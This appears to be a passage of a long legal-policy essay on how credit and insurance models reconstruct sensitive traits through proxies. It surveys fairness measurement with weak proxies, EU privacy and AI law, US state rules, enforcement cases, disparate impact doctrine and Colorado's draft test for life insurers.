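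measured gap = true gap × (1 − share of "A" labels that are wrong − share of "B" labels that are wrong)

If 20 percent of one set of labels and 10 percent of the other are wrong, a true gap of 20 percentage points will look like 14. Larger gaps shrink by more points, so bad labels understate bias most in the most biased models.

Testing a model with guessed traits can give misleading results. In *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes*, Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2022) used last names to guess the race of American defendants in the COMPAS dataset. Some models had a true disparity of more than 0.10 but a measured disparity of only 0.02. The guesses also made random forests look fairer than decision trees, when they were less fair.

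Their remedy is to use three inaccurate classifiers and work out the error rates from how often they agree. In a simple case, two groups are equally large, and the classifiers are all equally accurate and make their mistakes independently. If each is right with probability a, any two of them agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)²

If pairs agree 58 percent of the time, each classifier must be right 70 percent of the time, assuming it does better than chance. The measured gap is then 40 percent of the true gap, so the auditor can divide it by 0.4 to recover the true gap without learning anyone's race. If the classifiers differ in accuracy, the auditor needs a third one, because two classifiers give only one agreement rate from which to work out two unknown accuracies. With three classifiers, there are three agreement rates for three unknown accuracies. Zhu and colleagues prove that three classifiers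 are also necessary and sufficient in their more general setting.

On COMPAS, the three classifiers guessed race from names with an average accuracy of 68.85 percent. The usual measurement of the difference in predictions between groups was off by 41 to 51 percent of the true difference. The better version of the correction reduced that error to between 11 and 31 percent, which is still large in some cases. One likely reason is that the classifiers all read the same names, so their mistakes aren't independent.

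Zhu and colleagues argue that weak classifiers also protect privacy better than accurate ones. In a test on celebrity photographs, they flipped each gender prediction with probability 0.4, which lowered accuracy to 58.45 percent and gave each prediction an ε of 0.41, the same as in the earlier phone example. The usual measurement was off by 78 percent, while the two versions of the correction were off by 9 and 20 percent. But they added the noise to the predictions of a classifier that was right 92.55 percent of the time, so a company that did this would already have inferred gender accurately. They also simulated the other two classifiers, which made the independence requirement easier to meet.

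The argument is convincing for measuring a gap between large groups, which needs only totals, but less convincing for finding a proxy inside a model.

### Permission to use the real trait

The European Union, by contrast, allows some use of real sensitive data to look for bias. Article 10(5) of its AI Act originally gave this permission to providers of high-risk AI systems, which include most systems for assessing people's creditworthiness. According to Digital Policy Alert, the European Commission proposed a broader version in November 2025, as part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, and lawmakers reached a provisional agreement in May 2026.

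That version is now law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) entered into force on July 27, deleted Article 10(5) and replaced it with Article 4a. The new article also covers companies that use high-risk systems, and the providers and users of other AI systems and models. They may process "special categories" of data, such as religion and health, only where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and only under these conditions:

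- Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be good enough.
- The company limits reuse and access, applies strong security and privacy measures such as pseudonymization, and does not pass the data to anyone else.
- It records why it needed the data, and deletes them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

In January, the EU's data protection authorities recommended that such processing remain strictly necessary and clearly limited, according to the National Law Review. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, argues in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the final law weakens or complicates the safeguards.

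A European lender could therefore use applicants' religion now to test its model or to fit an eraser such as LEACE. Its duty under the AI Act to examine its data for bias begins only on December 2, 2027, the date the same regulation set for this class of high-risk systems. The new article creates no duty to look for bias in systems that aren't high-risk.

The lender and a regulator could disagree about the first condition. If weak proxies measure a gap well enough, the regulator might say the lender doesn't need anyone's real religion. The lender could reply that it needs accurate labels to find which part of the model causes the gap. Because the lender has to delete the data, it must also collect new data whenever the model or the mix of applicants changes. And the permission doesn't require applicants to answer, so the lender may learn least about those who most want to keep their religion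 private.

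## Does privacy law cover traits that are inferred?

Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, normally prohibits processing data on religion or health, so European companies need special permission to test a model with such data. "Processing" includes collecting, combining, using and publishing. The prohibition covers data "revealing" ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. It also covers genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data "concerning" health, sex life or sexual orientation.

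There are exceptions, such as explicit consent, data that people have manifestly made public themselves, and laws that serve a substantial public interest. But companies can't justify handling sensitive data by saying they need it for a contract or have a "legitimate interest" in it, as they commonly do with ordinary data. So if Anna's lender were in Europe, a lot would depend on whether her payments to a piano teacher "reveal" her religion.

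### The partner's name

The leading case on indirect disclosure is *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija*, which the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided in 2022. The case is named after Lithuania's Chief Official Ethics Commission and is usually known by its number, C-184/20.

To prevent corruption, Lithuania required people in public service to declare their private interests, and the commission published many of the declarations on its website. A declaration named the person's spouse or partner and listed gifts worth more than €150 and transactions worth more than €3,000. The director of a publicly funded environmental organization, whom the court calls OT, refused to file one. In February 2018 the commission found that he had broken the law. He sued, arguing that publication would violate his privacy and that of anyone he had to name.

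Lithuania had already tried to keep sensitive traits out of the declarations it published. It left out membership of political parties and trade unions, and the law forbade publishing "special personal data", which included information about a person's sex life. But the published declarations included the name of the official's partner, which usually indicates the partner's gender, and so the official's orientation.

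The Lithuanian court asked the CJEU whether publishing such names counted as processing sensitive data. Article 9 refers to data "revealing" religion but data "concerning" sexual orientation, which could be read as protecting inferred religion but not inferred orientation. The CJEU rejected this distinction, partly because the GDPR itself defines data "concerning" health as data that "reveal" a person's health status. It also reasoned that a narrow reading would defeat the law's aim of strong protection. Article 9 therefore covers publishing data that could indirectly disclose someone's orientation through "comparison or deduction".

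The court also ruled that the GDPR did not allow Lithuania to publish the partners' names. The website could refer to "a partner" and list that person's relevant interests, which would serve the purpose equally well. The commission had argued that it had too few staff to check every declaration itself, but the court held that a lack of resources can't justify interfering with fundamental rights.

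The deduction in this case takes one step and is usually right. The judgment doesn't settle how Article 9 treats an inference drawn from hundreds of weak proxies, or one that is often wrong.

### Probable and mistaken inferences

Two later judgments went further. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), Germany's competition authority had challenged Facebook's practice of linking people's accounts to their visits to other websites and apps. The CJEU held that Article 9 applies when such data can reveal a sensitive trait, for example through visits to a gay dating site. It applies whether or not the information is correct, whether or not the company was looking for it, and whether it concerns a user or someone else. Article 9 could therefore also protect a person like Maria, who has no account, or someone whom a model wrongly labels.

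The court also ruled that the exception for data people have "manifestly made public" covers clicking a Like button only if they had knowingly chosen, for instance in their settings, to show the information to an unlimited number of people. Facebook displayed Likes publicly by default when Kosinski and colleagues studied them, so those Likes would probably not have qualified unless users had made that choice.

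*Lindenapotheke* (2024) concerned a German pharmacist who sold medicines on Amazon's marketplace. A competitor sued him for collecting customers' data without their explicit consent. The medicines needed no prescription, and a customer might have bought them for someone else. The court's adviser, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, thought that conclusions about the customer's health were too hypothetical for Article 9. The judges disagreed. They held that orders for these medicines are health data even if there is only "a certain degree of probability" that the medicines are for the buyer, but they didn't say what degree is enough.

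On the same day, the court decided a case against Meta brought by the privacy activist Max Schrems. He had commissioned an analysis that concluded from his Facebook friends list that he was gay. The court held that his public statement about his orientation did not entitle Meta to process other data about his orientation. But neither this judgment nor the earlier ones decided whether a list of friends is itself sensitive data.

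### Does that make all data sensitive?

Critics object that if data is sensitive whenever it gives an indirect and uncertain clue to a sensitive trait, almost everything a company knows about a person is sensitive. The research on Likes partly supports this objection, since even one random Like could predict traits better than chance. In *Meta*, the court also held that when a company collects data as a set that can't be separated, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition. One payment to a congregation could then make an entire bank statement sensitive. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, had already warned in its 2020 guidelines on payment services that donations to churches or parties can reveal beliefs.

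One reply is that whether data are sensitive should depend on the company's purpose. *The Difficulty of Defining Sensitive Data* (Quinn and Malgieri, 2021) proposes considering purpose together with context. A shop that stores orders only to deliver them would then be treated differently from one that searches them for signs of illness. But a test based on purpose alone would not cover Anna's lender, which wants to predict repayment and has no interest in religion. It also fits badly with the *Meta* judgment, which made the company's aim irrelevant.

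The EDPB relied more on context in its 2021 guidelines on targeting social media users. A single record of a visit to a place of worship is generally not sensitive on its own, but it can become sensitive when combined with other data. A platform doesn't fall under Article 9 merely because someone could infer sensitive traits from its data, if it makes no such inferences and takes steps to prevent them. This approach is sensible for stored data but harder to apply to a model that combines data on hundreds of payees, because the combination reveals the trait and nobody may know that the model has inferred it.

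A court could also set a minimum probability, such as "more likely than not". A payment to the piano teacher would meet that test if most of the teacher's customers belong to the congregation. But the test would exclude some of the most dangerous inferences, such as those used to compile a list of supposedly gay men, most of them wrongly flagged, in a country that persecutes gay men.

The remaining reply is to accept that the category is very broad and let regulators concentrate on serious cases. In theory, this protects people best, but it leaves many ordinary businesses technically in breach and unsure which breaches a regulator will pursue.

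### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In 2025 the European Commission prepared the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. A draft leaked in early November would have limited Article 9's protection for most traits to data that "directly reveals" them. A partner's name would no longer have been protected as data about sexual orientation, and most of the proxies in the published studies would also have lost protection.

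The proposal the Commission published on November 19 dropped this change. It left the general prohibition in Article 9(1) unchanged and added two exceptions. One allows biometric checks of a person's identity when that person controls the means of verification. The other concerns artificial intelligence. According to a note by the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, it would apply only where a company does not aim to process sensitive data but some remain anyway.

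The EU's privacy authorities welcomed an AI exception in principle, as SCL's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus* reports. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) recommended adopting the exception. In written comments to the Council of the EU, Latvia objected that an exception for one technology would undermine the GDPR's neutrality between technologies. In a separate Council note, the presidency proposed narrowing it to "incidental and residual" processing.

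The governments agreed their negotiating position on October 21, 2026, in document ST 14756/2026. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, describes its AI exception as follows:

- Sensitive data may be present in training data only incidentally, and a company may not collect them on purpose.
- A company that finds such data must delete them.
- If deletion is technically impossible, the company must keep the data out of the system's outputs and away from third parties.

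White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* likewise describes new safeguards for using sensitive data in AI training and biometric verification. Neither account mentions a return of the "directly reveals" wording. The governments also kept the GDPR's existing definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to narrow.

The exception seems to have been written with identifiable items in mind, such as a diagnosis that turns up in text collected from the web. A lender could delete a column headed "religion", but if the clues to a customer's religion are spread over hundreds of payees, deleting them would mean deleting most of the data. The rule on outputs would not clearly help either, since a credit score can depend on religion without stating it.

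Another part of the position would allow companies to use ordinary personal data for AI without consent, on the basis of legitimate interest. According to Cornelißen, people would have a right to object, and the company's interest would still have to be weighed against theirs. noyb's *AI* (2026), a statement by the group that Schrems founded, argues that companies' interests would generally prevail in practice. If this became law, where courts draw the line between ordinary and sensitive data would matter even more.

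None of this is law yet. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. (noyb says Germany supported the AI provision, which could be true even if it voted against the package.) The European Parliament has yet to agree its position, and its two lead negotiators disagree. Marina Kaljurand, a social democrat, rejects any compromise on data protection, while Aura Salla, from the center-right, wants "real" deregulation (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*). They presented a first draft in July (Tar, 2026, *EU lawmakers' first draft sets stage for changes to Digital Omnibus package*), and other members responded with more than 1,500 amendments. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and can only then begin negotiating a final text with the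 Council and the Commission.

### European bans on particular uses

Some EU rules go beyond Article 9 but apply only to certain activities. Article 26(3) of the Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from showing people ads based on profiling that uses the GDPR's sensitive categories, even if those people consent. The ban has applied to platforms in general since February 2024, with exemptions for small companies.

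LinkedIn's response shows that the ban can affect relational proxies. The site had let advertisers target people by the LinkedIn groups they belonged to. Civil society groups complained that membership could reveal sensitive traits, and the Commission asked LinkedIn for information. In June 2024 LinkedIn voluntarily removed this option in Europe, so there was no ruling on whether group membership counts as sensitive data. It is also unclear how the ban applies to an automated system that does not name its categories, like Facebook's Special Ad tool.

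The EU's AI Act directly bans some inferences. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(g) has prohibited systems that use biometric data to categorize individuals in order to "deduce or infer" their race, political opinions, union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. Biometric data come from technical processing of someone's physical or behavioral characteristics, such as their face, voice or way of walking. Likes, purchases and lists of friends are not biometric data, so the ban doesn't cover a model that infers religion from them, even though it would probably be more accurate than one that uses faces.

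### How American states treat inferences

In the United States, state laws differ on whether an inference is itself sensitive data and on what a company may do with it.

| State | Treatment of inferences | Main limit on sensitive data |
|---|---|---|
| California | Inferences used to build a profile are personal data; data that reveal certain traits are sensitive | Consumers can restrict some uses |
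| Colorado | Inferences used to indicate certain traits are sensitive data | Consent, with a narrow exception |
| Maryland | Data "revealing" certain traits are sensitive, without a separate rule on inferences | No sale, and no processing unless strictly necessary for a requested product or service |

California's Consumer Privacy Act gives people a right to see the inferences a company has drawn about them. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that this right covers inferences a company generates internally, even from public records, although the company need not disclose trade secrets. But the right to restrict the use of sensitive data does not apply if a company handles the data "without the purpose of inferring characteristics". This is a version of the purpose test that the CJEU rejected.

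Colorado's rules address inferred traits most explicitly. In their example, precise location data may not be sensitive in general, but it becomes sensitive when a company uses it to infer that someone visited a mosque and what that person's religion is. Without consent, a company may make such an inference about an adult only if the purpose is obvious from the context. The company must also delete the inference within 24 hours, and it may not share it with anyone or use it for any other purpose.

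Maryland's law is stricter because its ban on selling sensitive data applies even when the person consents. Courts would have to decide whether data that only indirectly point to a religion are "revealing" it. If they followed the CJEU, the law would cover many relational proxies. None of the three states lists political opinions as sensitive data. Their laws also largely exempt banks and other financial institutions, or the data those institutions handle under federal financial privacy law. Anna's lender might therefore have very few obligations to her under any of these laws.

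Several changes took effect in 2026. In January, California began requiring businesses to assess the risks before they use automated processing to infer traits such as health or interests from a person's presence in a sensitive location, such as a place of worship. Maryland's law began to apply to data processing on April 1. In July, Connecticut consumers gained an explicit right to see inferences derived from their data.

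### Enforcement against inferences

Regulators have occasionally punished the inference itself. In the clearest case, the UK's Information Commissioner fined Easylife, a catalog retailer, £1.35 million in 2022 for guessing the medical conditions of 145,400 customers from their purchases. The fine was issued under the version of the GDPR that the UK kept after leaving the EU. If someone bought a jar opener or a dinner tray, for example, the company assumed the person had arthritis and phoned to sell joint patches. Easylife appealed, and the regulator later agreed to reduce the fine to £250,000.

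Austria's data protection authority fined the country's postal service €18 million in 2019, partly for estimating how likely people were to favor particular political parties and selling the results. A court annulled the fine the next year on procedural grounds. One man whom the service had linked to a party also sued for damages, although it had not passed that estimate on to anyone. In 2023 the CJEU ruled in his case that people are entitled to compensation for a GDPR breach only if it harmed them, though the harm need not be serious.

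Norway's regulator fined the dating app Grindr 65 million kroner in 2021 for sharing users' data with advertisers without valid consent. It reasoned that using Grindr strongly suggests that a person belongs to a sexual minority, so even the app's name was sensitive. According to *Digitaler Omnibus*, a page on the news site netzpolitik.org, a Microsoft subsidiary also had to pay a record fine over sensitive Grindr data in 2026.

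In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used its general power against unfair business practices to accuse the data broker Gravy Analytics of selling inferences about people's health, politics and religion, drawn from the places they visited. Its complaint against another broker, X-Mode, described lists of people who had visited certain medical offices in Ohio. The resulting settlements restrict how the companies use data about visits to sites such as clinics and places of worship. The settlements bind only those companies, but they show that American regulators can treat an inference as a harm even without a law like Article 9.

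California has come close to the same position. In 2025 the health website Healthline agreed to pay $1.55 million to settle claims that, among other things, it had shared with advertisers the titles of articles people had read. Some of the titles suggested that the reader had just been diagnosed with a disease. In January 2026 the state's privacy agency fined Datamasters, which sold lists of people with conditions such as Alzheimer's disease, but the fine was for failing to register as a data broker, not for making or selling the lists.

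In nearly all these cases, the company had named the trait or passed on information that nearly named it. Investigators could find a list of people with "arthritis" or a score for a political party, but at Anna's lender they would find only unlabeled numbers.

### A right to reasonable inferences

*A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2019) argues that European law gives people weaker control over inferences than over the data they supply. In a 2014 case about residence permits, for example, the EU's Court of Justice held that the facts in an applicant's file were personal data but that an official's legal analysis of them was not. An inference about someone's future is also hard to correct, since there may be no fact yet to compare it with.

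They propose a new right for "high-risk" inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or damage reputations and are hard to verify but feed into important decisions. Before using one, a company would have to explain three things:

- why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference
- why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the decision
- whether the data and method are accurate and statistically reliable

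People could then challenge an inference they thought unreasonable.

The last requirement would expose many of the weak predictions in the published studies. An accurate prediction of religion could still fail the other two requirements. The proposal also suits Anna's case better than a rule about sensitive labels, because it covers her lender's prediction of repayment. The lender would have to justify using her payees to make that prediction, even if it never inferred her religion.

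But someone would still have to decide which bases are acceptable, and people disagree about that. Anna would also need to suspect a problem before she could bring a challenge. The lender might truthfully tell her that regular spending predicts repayment, without mentioning that payments to her piano teacher also correlate with membership of a congregation, a link that only a test of the model could reveal.

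### Regulating harm instead of types of data

Solove (2024), in *Data Is What Data Does*, thinks that lists of sensitive data are unworkable. The lists are arbitrary, he argues, and machine learning can infer the listed traits from most other data. Protecting the data that support such inferences would extend the category to nearly everything, but leaving them out makes the protection easy to avoid. He would regulate each use of data according to the harm and risk it creates.

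His dilemma describes the European debate well, since the CJEU chose one side and the leaked draft the other. But "most" data do not support a reliable inference about every trait. Spotify playlists barely predicted country, and an attack trained on one financial network did little better than chance on another. A court might keep the category within limits by asking for evidence of what a company's data can reveal.

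Regulating by harm would treat an advertiser's crude guess differently from a police list, even if both came from the same Likes. It would also cover unlabeled representations, because a regulator would look at what the lender did to applicants. But harm often appears late, is spread over many people or stays hidden, as when Anna never learns why her score is low. A prohibition on a type of data can stop a company before anyone is hurt, while a risk-based rule can do so only if the company or a regulator recognizes the risk in advance, and companies have an incentive to judge it small. The two approaches can be combined, as the AI Act partly does with its short list of forbidden uses.

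### Governing data together

*A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (Viljoen, 2021) begins with a problem that is not central to either of the other proposals. Privacy law mostly deals with the relationship between a person and the company that collects that person's data, which Viljoen calls vertical. But data are valuable largely because they can be used to learn about other people with similar features, and she calls the relationships among these people horizontal. For example, Anna's lender can connect her piano teacher to the congregation only because other customers let it see their payments.

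Giving each of those customers stronger rights would not help Anna much, because they may be happy to share their data, and paying them for it could encourage them to share. Viljoen therefore argues that decisions about such data should be made democratically, through public institutions that take account of everyone the data affect. Such an institution might let lenders use total spending but not the identity of each payee, which would protect Anna whatever other customers had agreed to.

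This fits the technical evidence better than individual consent does, because hiding a signal works best when many people do it together. It also addresses Maria's problem, because a limit on uploading address books would protect people who have no account and never had a chance to refuse.

The proposal is the least developed of the three as a set of legal rules. Voting also doesn't automatically protect minorities. If a congregation's members are a fifth of the population, the other four fifths may prefer cheaper loans to a ban on the data that reveal who those members are. An institution of this kind would need limits on what a majority can approve, and for sensitive traits those limits might look much like Article 9.

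## Does discrimination law reach decisions made through proxies?

Discrimination law could apply to Anna's low credit score even if no court ever classed her payments as sensitive data, because it limits how a company may treat her, whereas privacy law limits what the company may know. But much of discrimination law was designed for people who discriminate knowingly, and nobody at her lender chose to use religion.

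### Two kinds of discrimination in America and in Europe

*Disparate treatment*, the American legal term for intentional discrimination, means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. It doesn't require hatred. A bank that redlines a district because its residents are Black is engaging in disparate treatment even if it only wants to make money.

*Disparate impact* is discrimination identified by its effects, and it does not require intent. The Supreme Court recognized it in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), which involved a North Carolina company that required a high school diploma for its better jobs. In the 1960 census, 34 percent of white men in the state had a diploma, compared with 12 percent of Black men. The company lost because it could not show that a diploma was related to doing the work, even though the lower courts had found no discriminatory purpose.

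European Union law makes a similar distinction. *Direct discrimination* means treating someone less favorably than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected attribute. *Indirect discrimination* means that an apparently neutral rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Direct discrimination does not require intent, unlike disparate treatment, and only narrow exceptions can excuse it.

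A proxy can be so close to the trait that relying on it counts as direct discrimination. In *Dekker* (1990), the EU's Court of Justice held that an employer who refused to hire a woman because she was pregnant had directly discriminated on the basis of sex, since only women could be refused for that reason. Payments to Anna's piano teacher are a much looser proxy, since a quarter of the teacher's customers in the earlier example of 1,000 loan applicants didn't belong to the congregation.

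| Type of discrimination | Must someone intend it? | Can the company justify it? | Would a model that reconstructs a trait unprompted breach the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disparate treatment (US) | Yes | Rarely | Usually not |
| Disparate impact (US) | No | Yes, by business need | Yes, if the justification fails and the law in question covers effects |
| Direct discrimination (EU) | No | Only under narrow exceptions | Probably only if the proxy is inseparable from the trait |
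| Indirect discrimination (EU) | No | Yes, by a legitimate aim and necessary means | Yes, if the justification fails |

The attributes the law covers also depend on the setting. The EU's ban on racial discrimination extends to goods and services, but its ban on religious discrimination covers only employment and training. In Europe, Anna would have to rely on national law, which goes further in many countries.

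### The case that intent rules miss these models

*Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) makes the best-known argument that existing law is badly suited to such models. It deals mainly with hiring and Title VII, the American statute on employment discrimination. A model can learn from past decisions that were prejudiced, or from features that happen to track group membership. Barocas and Selbst argue that the resulting discrimination is "almost always an unintentional emergent property of the algorithm's use". Because no programmer chose it, a plaintiff claiming disparate treatment can't point to anyone's intent.

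Disparate impact is the obvious alternative, but they doubt that it would work well either. An employer can defend a practice by showing that it predicts something relevant to the job, and the model is built to predict such things. This objection is stronger than it may appear, because training leads a model to reconstruct a trait only when doing so improves its predictions. An employer whose model relies on a reconstructed trait can therefore often use this defense.

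A court would also have to decide how much correlation with a protected attribute is too much. Barocas (2019) says in the lecture slides *How Machines Learn to Discriminate* that there is no obvious way to tell when a relevant attribute tracks a protected one closely enough to be worrisome, or when it is relevant enough to justify its use anyway.

This question reflects a disagreement about what discrimination law is for. The *anticlassification* theory holds that nobody should make decisions based on group membership, while the *antisubordination* theory holds that the law should keep groups from being held in a lower position. A model without a religion column satisfies a simple version of anticlassification but may still violate antisubordination.

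Once the lender has tested its model and found the proxy, it uses the proxy knowingly, but under American constitutional law knowledge alone does not establish intentional discrimination. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a hiring preference for veterans that everyone knew would mostly benefit men, because the state had not adopted it *in order to* disadvantage women. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's new commentary on proxies covers only those designed or applied with the intention of disadvantaging a group, so it probably would not cover Anna's lender either.

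Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig and colleagues offered a more optimistic reply in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018). An investigator can rerun a model thousands of times with one fact changed, which is impossible with a loan officer's decision. With good record-keeping rules, discrimination by algorithms could be easier to prove than discrimination by people. This is right for an investigator with full access, but a rejected applicant has no such access, and the tests for proxy use also need data on the trait.

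Cofone, a law professor at McGill University, considers blocking attributes ineffective and proposes altering the training data so that the model does not produce a disparate impact. This avoids a later argument about intent, but someone still has to decide which differences between groups the altered data should preserve.

### When the disadvantaged person is not a member

Suppose Anna doesn't share her piano teacher's religion. A model can still give her a lower score because it groups her with people who do. European law addresses whether this can count as religious discrimination against her, even though she doesn't belong to that religion.

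Sharon Coleman, a legal secretary in London, was not disabled but had a disabled son. She said her employer treated her worse than colleagues whose children were not disabled, for example when she asked for flexible hours. In *Coleman* (2008), the Court of Justice held that the EU's ban on direct disability discrimination protected her too, because it applies to treatment on the ground of disability and not only to disabled people.

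The facts of *CHEZ* (2015) are much closer to a relational proxy. Anelia Nikolova ran a grocery in a mostly Roma district of Dupnitsa, Bulgaria. The electricity company CHEZ had put the district's meters on poles six to seven meters up, where customers couldn't read them, while those in other districts were at about 1.7 meters. The company said it wanted to prevent tampering and illegal connections. Nikolova was not Roma, but the measure disadvantaged her along with her neighbors.

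The court held that she could rely on the ban on ethnic discrimination, whether direct or indirect. It left the Bulgarian court to decide which kind this was, and pointed to evidence that the company had acted on an assumption about Roma. Even if the discrimination was indirect, the company would have to show that no less burdensome measure would work, and the court noted that the practice was offensive and stigmatizing.

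The legal scholar Sandra Wachter applied these cases to online profiling in *Affinity Profiling and Discrimination by Association in Online Behavioural Advertising* (2020). Platforms often group people by *affinity*, meaning a presumed interest, and then say they have not classified anyone by ethnicity or religion. Facebook's "ethnic affinity" label was one such category. Wachter argues that this distinction should not matter, and that if people in an affinity group are disadvantaged because of the group's link to a protected attribute, each of them should be able to complain, including those who lack the attribute.

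This would give a claim to people whom a model has labeled wrongly, and people it has labeled correctly could sue without disclosing the trait, so Anna would not have to tell a court what she believes. American lending rules already contain a similar protection. The official commentary on Regulation B has long barred lenders from discriminating against applicants because of their personal or business dealings with members of a religion. Anna's payments fit that description almost exactly, but she would still have to show that the lender acted *because of* the religion.

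The argument's most basic limit is that the association must lead to an attribute that some law protects. A model might give worse terms to dog owners, people who play video games at night, or a cluster of customers that has no name. None of these groups can rely on *CHEZ* unless membership in the group is also a proxy for ethnicity or another protected attribute. In a later article, *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (2022), Wachter argued that the law should protect such groups too.

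Discrimination by a model is also harder to prove. Everyone in Dupnitsa could see which district had its meters on poles, but the piano teacher's customers don't know that a model treats them alike and can't compare their scores with anyone else's.

### The American retreat from effects

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281. HUD (2026), the federal housing department, quotes the order as making it government policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". Federal agencies have since followed it in several fields:

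- In December 2025 the Justice Department rescinded the impact provisions of its rules for organizations that receive federal money, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026).
- In January 2026 HUD proposed removing its own rule on discriminatory effects in housing and leaving the question to the courts.
- The CFPB's deletion of the effects test in lending took effect on July 21. The agency had received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, as Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports.
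- The Transportation Department announced a similar change in June, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). The Education Department did the same for schools in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

An executive order can't repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and in 2015 the Supreme Court confirmed in *Inclusive Communities* that the Fair Housing Act allows such claims, so a mortgage lender can still face a claim based on effects. The Court required a strong causal link between the policy and the disparity, as Georgetown Law's *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* explains. LexBlog's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) predicts that the change will matter most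 for credit cards, personal loans and most car loans, where the Fair Housing Act doesn't apply. Anna's loan is probably in this group.

The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers discriminatory effects. According to Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B*, the CFPB points out that the statute doesn't mention effects and that the old rule relied only on legislative history. But HUD stressed in its own proposal that since a 2024 Supreme Court ruling, judges no longer defer to an agency's interpretation of a statute. That applies to both the CFPB's new reading and its old one.

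### What states do instead

In *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, the attorneys general of Massachusetts and 13 other states replied that disparate impact remains unlawful under state and federal civil rights statutes, whatever federal agencies choose to enforce. The guidance creates no new duties, but it is a warning about whom they may sue. In September, Place (2026) reported in *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement* that California's legislature had passed a bill to step up enforcement in lending and housing.

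Massachusetts had already shown how a state can use the effect test against a model. In July 2025 its attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company. One of Earnest's models had scored applicants partly by the average loan default rate at the college they had attended, which the attorney general alleged penalized Black and Hispanic applicants. The college is a relational proxy based on co-membership, because the model used other students' defaults to score the applicant.

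In 2026 Colorado revised its broad 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination before it had been used much. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the new version as focused more on outcomes than on the technology. Colorado's rules for insurers are older and more specific.

### Colorado's test for insurers

A Colorado statute, *Insurers' use of external consumer data and information sources* (Colorado Revised Statutes, 2021), forbids insurers to use outside data about consumers, or models built on it, in a way that unfairly discriminates on the basis of attributes including race, religion, sex, sexual orientation and disability. The statute's definition of this data includes "social media habits" and "purchasing habits", so it covers many of the proxies in the published studies.

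An insurer discriminates unfairly under this law if its data or model correlates with a protected attribute, its use leads to a disproportionately negative outcome for the protected group, and that outcome exceeds "the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice", such as the group's actual losses. The last condition lets insurers keep using a predictor that tracks real risk, though the statute doesn't specify how closely it must track that risk.

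In 2023 the state's insurance regulator drafted a test for life insurers, the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Concerning Quantitative Testing of External Consumer Data and Information Sources*. It works as follows:

1. The insurer estimates each applicant's race from first name, surname and location, with a version of the method that Meta uses for housing ads.
2. It checks whether Black, Hispanic or Asian applicants have a different approval rate from white applicants, after allowing for policy type, amount of cover, age, gender and tobacco use. If the difference is statistically significant and amounts to five percentage points or more, the insurer must investigate further.
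3. It makes a similar check on prices. The trigger is a significant difference and a price per $1,000 of cover at least 5 percent above the average.
4. To find the cause, it fits two regressions that predict its own decisions or prices from all its variables, one with estimated race and one without. If the weight on any item of outside data differs between the two, the draft treats that item as unfairly discriminatory, and the insurer must fix the problem at once.

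The last step adds the trait to a model, as Pope and Sydnor's method does, but that model predicts the wrong thing. Suppose an insurer charges $2.00 per $1,000 of cover, plus $0.40 for members of a certain online group. Half of its Black customers and a tenth of its white customers belong to the group. Black customers then pay $2.20 on average and white customers $2.04. If Black customers are a tenth of the total, they pay 7 percent more than the overall average, which triggers the investigation.

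In the first regression, membership adds $0.40 to the price. The second gives the same result, because race makes no difference to the price once membership is known. The surcharge would pass this test even if membership predicted early death only because it was a proxy for race. To detect that, the regressions would have to predict deaths instead of prices.

The step can also fail in the other direction, because the draft sets no minimum size for a difference. Real pricing models are rarely simple sums, so adding race to a regression will usually shift many weights slightly, and each slight shift could count as a difference.

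Errors in the race estimates make the earlier steps less reliable too. Debevoise's *Colorado Approves Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers* (2025) objects that the method introduces a significant error rate. With the error rates in the earlier example of mislabeled groups, a true gap of seven points would appear as 4.9 points, just below the threshold.

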